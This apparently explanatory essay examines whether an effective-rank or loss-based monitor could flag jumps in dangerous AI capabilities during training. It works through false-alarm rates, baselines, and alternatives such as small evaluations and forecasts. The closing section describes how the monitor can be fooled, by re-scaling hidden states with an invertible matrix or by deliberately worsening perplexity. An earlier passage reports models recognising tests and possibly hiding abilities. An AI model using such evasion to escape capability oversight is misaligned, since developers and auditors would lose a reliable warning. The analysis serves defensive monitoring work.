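The alarm goes off when the running total S passes 4. Suppose six successive readings, measured in standard deviations from the baseline, are 0.2, −0.3, 1.5, 2.0, 1.8 and 1.4. S is then 0, 0, 1.0, 2.5, 3.8 and 4.7, so the sixth reading sets off the alarm, although no reading is above 2. A second total has to track unusually low readings, because effective rank could move either way.

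If the readings were independent and followed a bell curve, these settings would give a false alarm about once every 170 checkpoints. But the weights barely change between neighbouring checkpoints, so their readings are not independent, and one odd stretch of training could push the total past 4 without any jump in ability.

The baseline is also hard to estimate because developers have few comparable runs. With three earlier runs, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is from about half the estimate to six times it. An alarm set at two estimated standard deviations might therefore be anywhere from about a third of a true standard deviation to about four.

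Choosing the prompts already requires naming the danger, so the monitor cannot cover a risk that the developer has not thought of.

The prompts may also differ from the training text. Billa considers this a central reason that effective rank gave no consistent warning of individual skills in Pythia. In the small algorithmic networks, the diagnostic inputs had the same form as the training examples, while the Pythia prompts were what Billa calls "external probes". Hazardous passages would also be external if the developer had filtered such material out of the training text.

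### How many alarms would be real

Suppose a run has 1,000 checkpoints, and a jump in a dangerous ability happens at 10 of them. The monitor catches 75% of the jumps and raises a false alarm at 5% of the other checkpoints. These figures are invented, and Billa's precursor rates do not support them, because those rates cover only skills that did appear.

- True alarms: 10 × 0.75 = 7.5
- False alarms: 990 × 0.05 = 49.5
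- Share of alarms that are real: 7.5/57 = 13%

The share depends much more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate:

| Real jumps | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 5% | 7.5 | 49.5 | 13% |
| 10 | 95% | 5% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| 10 | 75% | 1% | 7.5 | 9.9 | 43% |
| 1 | 75% | 5% | 0.75 | 50 | 1.5% |

The last row may be the most realistic, since a single run is unlikely to include ten separate dangerous jumps. Monitoring more domains leads to more false alarms. If 20 monitors each had a 5% false-alarm rate and their errors were independent, 64% of checkpoints would have at least one false alarm.

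If errors at successive checkpoints were independent, requiring two alarms in a row would lower the false-alarm rate to 0.25% and the detection rate to 56%, so about 69% of alarms would be real. But whatever caused a false alarm at one checkpoint will often still be there at the next, so the actual improvement would be smaller.

A low share of real alarms can be acceptable if checking them takes little work, and 57 full evaluations are far fewer than the 1,000 needed to test every checkpoint. But the developer could spread the same 57 evaluations evenly over the run, one about every 18 checkpoints. A model usually keeps an ability once it has it, so if the evaluations are reliable, this schedule would find all ten jumps, with an average delay of about nine checkpoints, while the monitor would miss two or three of them.

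The monitor is therefore worth having only if its alarms come early enough for the saved time to matter. If it goes off before the ability appears, a regular schedule cannot match it. If it goes off when the ability appears, it detects the ability an average of nine checkpoints sooner than the schedule would, which could be hours or weeks depending on how often the developer saves checkpoints.

### The case for a monitor

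Computing the readings takes little compute compared with training. For a 7-billion-parameter model, they would take about 10¹⁷ operations per checkpoint, or 10²⁰ for 1,000 checkpoints. Training such a model on 4 trillion tokens takes about 1.7 × 10²³ operations, so the monitor would add roughly 0.06%.

A small test can take even less compute. Five hundred multiple-choice questions of 200 tokens each take about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, around one seventy-fifth of what the monitor uses per checkpoint. The monitor saves expert time, because nobody has to write or check answers, and it uses far less compute than tests in which the model works on a long task with tools. But a developer can reuse a set of questions at every checkpoint, so the monitor saves only a modest amount of expert time in any domain that already has a good test.

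The monitor also does not score the model's answers, which could matter if a model recognises a test and behaves differently. METR's *Notes* summarise a November 2026 study by Girit, Hariharan and Shor, which covers 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as intended) and 36 of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the environment looked fake.

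This result does not show that models hide what they can do. A model that did might still process a question much as it would when answering honestly, and its hidden states could contain evidence of the ability. Effective rank is a crude way to look for that evidence. Recognising a test could also change the hidden states, so an alarm might only mean that the model had learned what tests look like. Ordinary passages would probably cause this kind of false alarm less often than exam questions.

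### What a monitor could miss or misread

An alarm does not show which skill changed. If the effective rank of virology passages rises, the model may have learned to plan dangerous experiments, learned more virus names, or become better at reading scientific abstracts. Subtracting the control set's reading removes changes common to all biology text, but not harmless changes specific to virology. In Pythia, effective rank fell slowly on both arithmetic and other prompts during a known jump in arithmetic ability, so subtracting a control reading would have left little to detect.

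The baseline also shifts whenever the developer changes the training recipe. Kulkarni and colleagues found that batch size and weight decay change effective rank. They advise comparing geometric measures only between models trained with matching settings, and only alongside task-based evaluations. Developers rarely repeat a large run with the same settings, because a new run is usually meant to improve on the last one.

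Training data changes too. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. At their largest scale, better data improved computing efficiency 12-fold, and better model recipes improved it 3.7-fold. If large runs are similar, developers have the most reason to change the data, which directly shapes the representations.

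Models gain some abilities after pretraining. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved capability but barely changed loss. A geometric monitor could also be used at this stage, but it would need a separate baseline, because effective rank responds differently to different kinds of post-training.

Other abilities may not alter the readings at all. Connecting a model to a laboratory database or a code interpreter can make it more dangerous without changing its weights, so the same passages still produce exactly the same hidden states. A reading taken at the end of a passage also does not show how well the model would use the thousands of tokens it might write next, and much of reasoning models' skill lies in using those tokens.

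### Small evaluations and forecasts from smaller models

Frequent small evaluations are the most direct alternative to geometry statistics. On 500 four-option questions, a model that guesses will average 25%, with a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. A score of 31% is about three standard errors above chance, so the developer can detect a fairly small improvement and knows which ability has improved.

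Small tests can also mismeasure capability. A multiple-choice test may measure knowledge of virology without showing whether the model could guide someone through an experiment. METR's *Notes* report that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions by recent AI agents that pass the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, so such a score can overstate how useful a model is. A poor prompt can also lead a test to understate a model's usefulness. A developer could use a small test as the alarm and then check the result with a broader evaluation.

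Downstream scaling laws predict benchmark scores before the run begins. The developer trains a series of small models, fits a curve relating compute or loss to benchmark performance, and extends it to the large model. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six forecasting methods by testing how well each would have predicted known scores. Some methods predict benchmark scores directly from compute or release date. Others first predict a general measure of ability, such as a rating based on people's preferences between models, and use that to predict the score.

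A forecast of this kind gives the developer an expected test score to compare with the model's actual score. If the forecast for a cyberattack test is 20% at the halfway point and the model scores 45%, the developer has a clear reason to investigate. Such forecasts are less accurate on benchmarks whose scores fluctuate between neighbouring checkpoints. They are also of little help with a skill that none of the smaller models has, because those models all score zero and there is no trend to extrapolate.

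### Pretraining loss and the break in 2026

The monitor's pass through the model also gives the loss on the hazardous passages. If that loss drops faster than the loss on the control passages, the model is getting better at predicting the hazardous text in particular. This comparison is easier to interpret than a change in effective rank, and it requires no extra labels.

Pachocki proposes safety standards based on the overall loss, with limits that developers would not cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. In the central passage, quoted in Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity, another name for the loss, reaches about 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's data. At that level, the typical probability of the correct token is about one half.

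The loss does not show what those capabilities would be. Pachocki does not know, and says that developers may not be testing for them today. In Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky says that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Effective rank does not show which abilities a model has either, so developers using either measure still need to test for the particular ability.

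OpenAI's figures show how quickly a baseline can go out of date. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models by release date. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which means the typical probability of the correct token rose by about 2% a year and then by about 17% a year. The size of the break depends on how the lines are fitted, and METR gives a range of four to ten times faster, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

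An alarm based on the 2022–2025 trend would have gone off in 2026, but people disagree about what it would have meant. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, attributes the break from the trend to OpenAI solving its pretraining problems after about two years of failing to scale up, then applying two years of accumulated research at once. Mowshowitz reports a worry that the shape of the curve is partly a measurement artefact, because the set of unseen code is small and the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the break. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, which makes a pure artefact less likely.

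Two general measures of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index, show no matching break. Techkoll describes a hypothesis from METR researchers, published on 5 December 2026, that could explain this. Models also differ in how effectively they use many output tokens, and progress on this can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely changes. OpenAI's models may have improved in one way for some years and then in the other, which would have kept the combined trend smooth.

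Mowshowitz notes that pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, even though reasoning models made great progress in that time. A monitor that tracked only OpenAI's pretraining loss would have missed most of that progress, then raised an alarm in 2026, when the capability indices showed no unusual change.

The faster improvement causes a different problem for a monitor within a single run. The developer has to decide which checkpoint of an old run to compare with each new one. Matching by training step is unreliable if the model learns faster under the new recipe, because it will be further along at every step. Matching by loss avoids this, but a better model will eventually reach a lower loss than any earlier run did, and after that there is no old checkpoint to compare it with. New abilities are most likely to appear in that part of the run, which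 becomes larger the faster the loss falls from one model to the next.

Differences between tokenizers can also distort comparisons. If two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, with a total loss of 117, but one tokenizer splits it into 130 tokens and the other into 180, the loss per token is 0.90 for the first model and 0.65 for the second. Only the second then appears to have passed a limit of 0.68. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's and would look closer to any fixed limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of words or characters fixes this problem for loss. Ivanov made such a correction and got much the same results from web text, code and other material. A geometric baseline can't be corrected so simply, because a new tokenizer changes which vectors the monitor collects.

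### Optimising against the monitor

Once an alarm has consequences, developers have a reason to avoid triggering it. Effective rank is easy to manipulate because a developer can change it without changing the model's behavior.

Multiply every final hidden state *h* by an invertible matrix A, and replace the output weights W with WA⁻¹. The scores for the next token stay the same:

WA⁻¹(A*h*) = W*h*

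The spectrum of the hidden states, however, can take almost any shape. The earlier example cloud had variances of 14, 4, 1 and 1 and an effective rank of 2.39. Stretching its second axis by a factor of 1.87 and the last two by 3.74 makes all four variances equal and raises the effective rank to 4, but the model still gives exactly the same answers. A developer could choose a new matrix at each checkpoint to keep effective rank at its baseline while the model's abilities grew.

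This trick doesn't change the loss, which depends only on the model's outputs, but developers can manipulate the loss in other ways. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that developers could surely make perplexity worse with little effort while barely harming the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be simple, but thinks most other plausible measures are easier to game.

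Larsen and colleagues suggest that outside auditors read the training algorithms and datasets, and run further training to bring out abilities a developer has hidden. They add that it may be unclear what counts as gaming. A company could have good reasons to change its tokenizer or train a model to predict several tokens at once, and either could affect the measured loss. Effective rank has the same problem, because ordinary choices such as batch size affect it.

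A team can select for settings that avoid the alarm without intending to, if it restarts a run whenever the alarm goes off and keeps whichever settings stop it. Some of those settings will prevent the dangerous ability, but others will only change the geometry. Adding the statistic to the training loss would target it more directly, and Rudman and Eickhoff's fine-tuning experiments show that a loss term can push variance into more directions or fewer.

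Lorica notes Anthropic's concern that a cap on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. An alarm that covered only pretraining could have the same effect.

A developer can reduce these risks by hiding the monitor's prompts and choice of layer from the team that sets the training recipe, and by using alarms only to add evaluations to a fixed schedule. The absence of an alarm would then never be a reason to skip a test, so there would be less to gain from manipulating the monitor.
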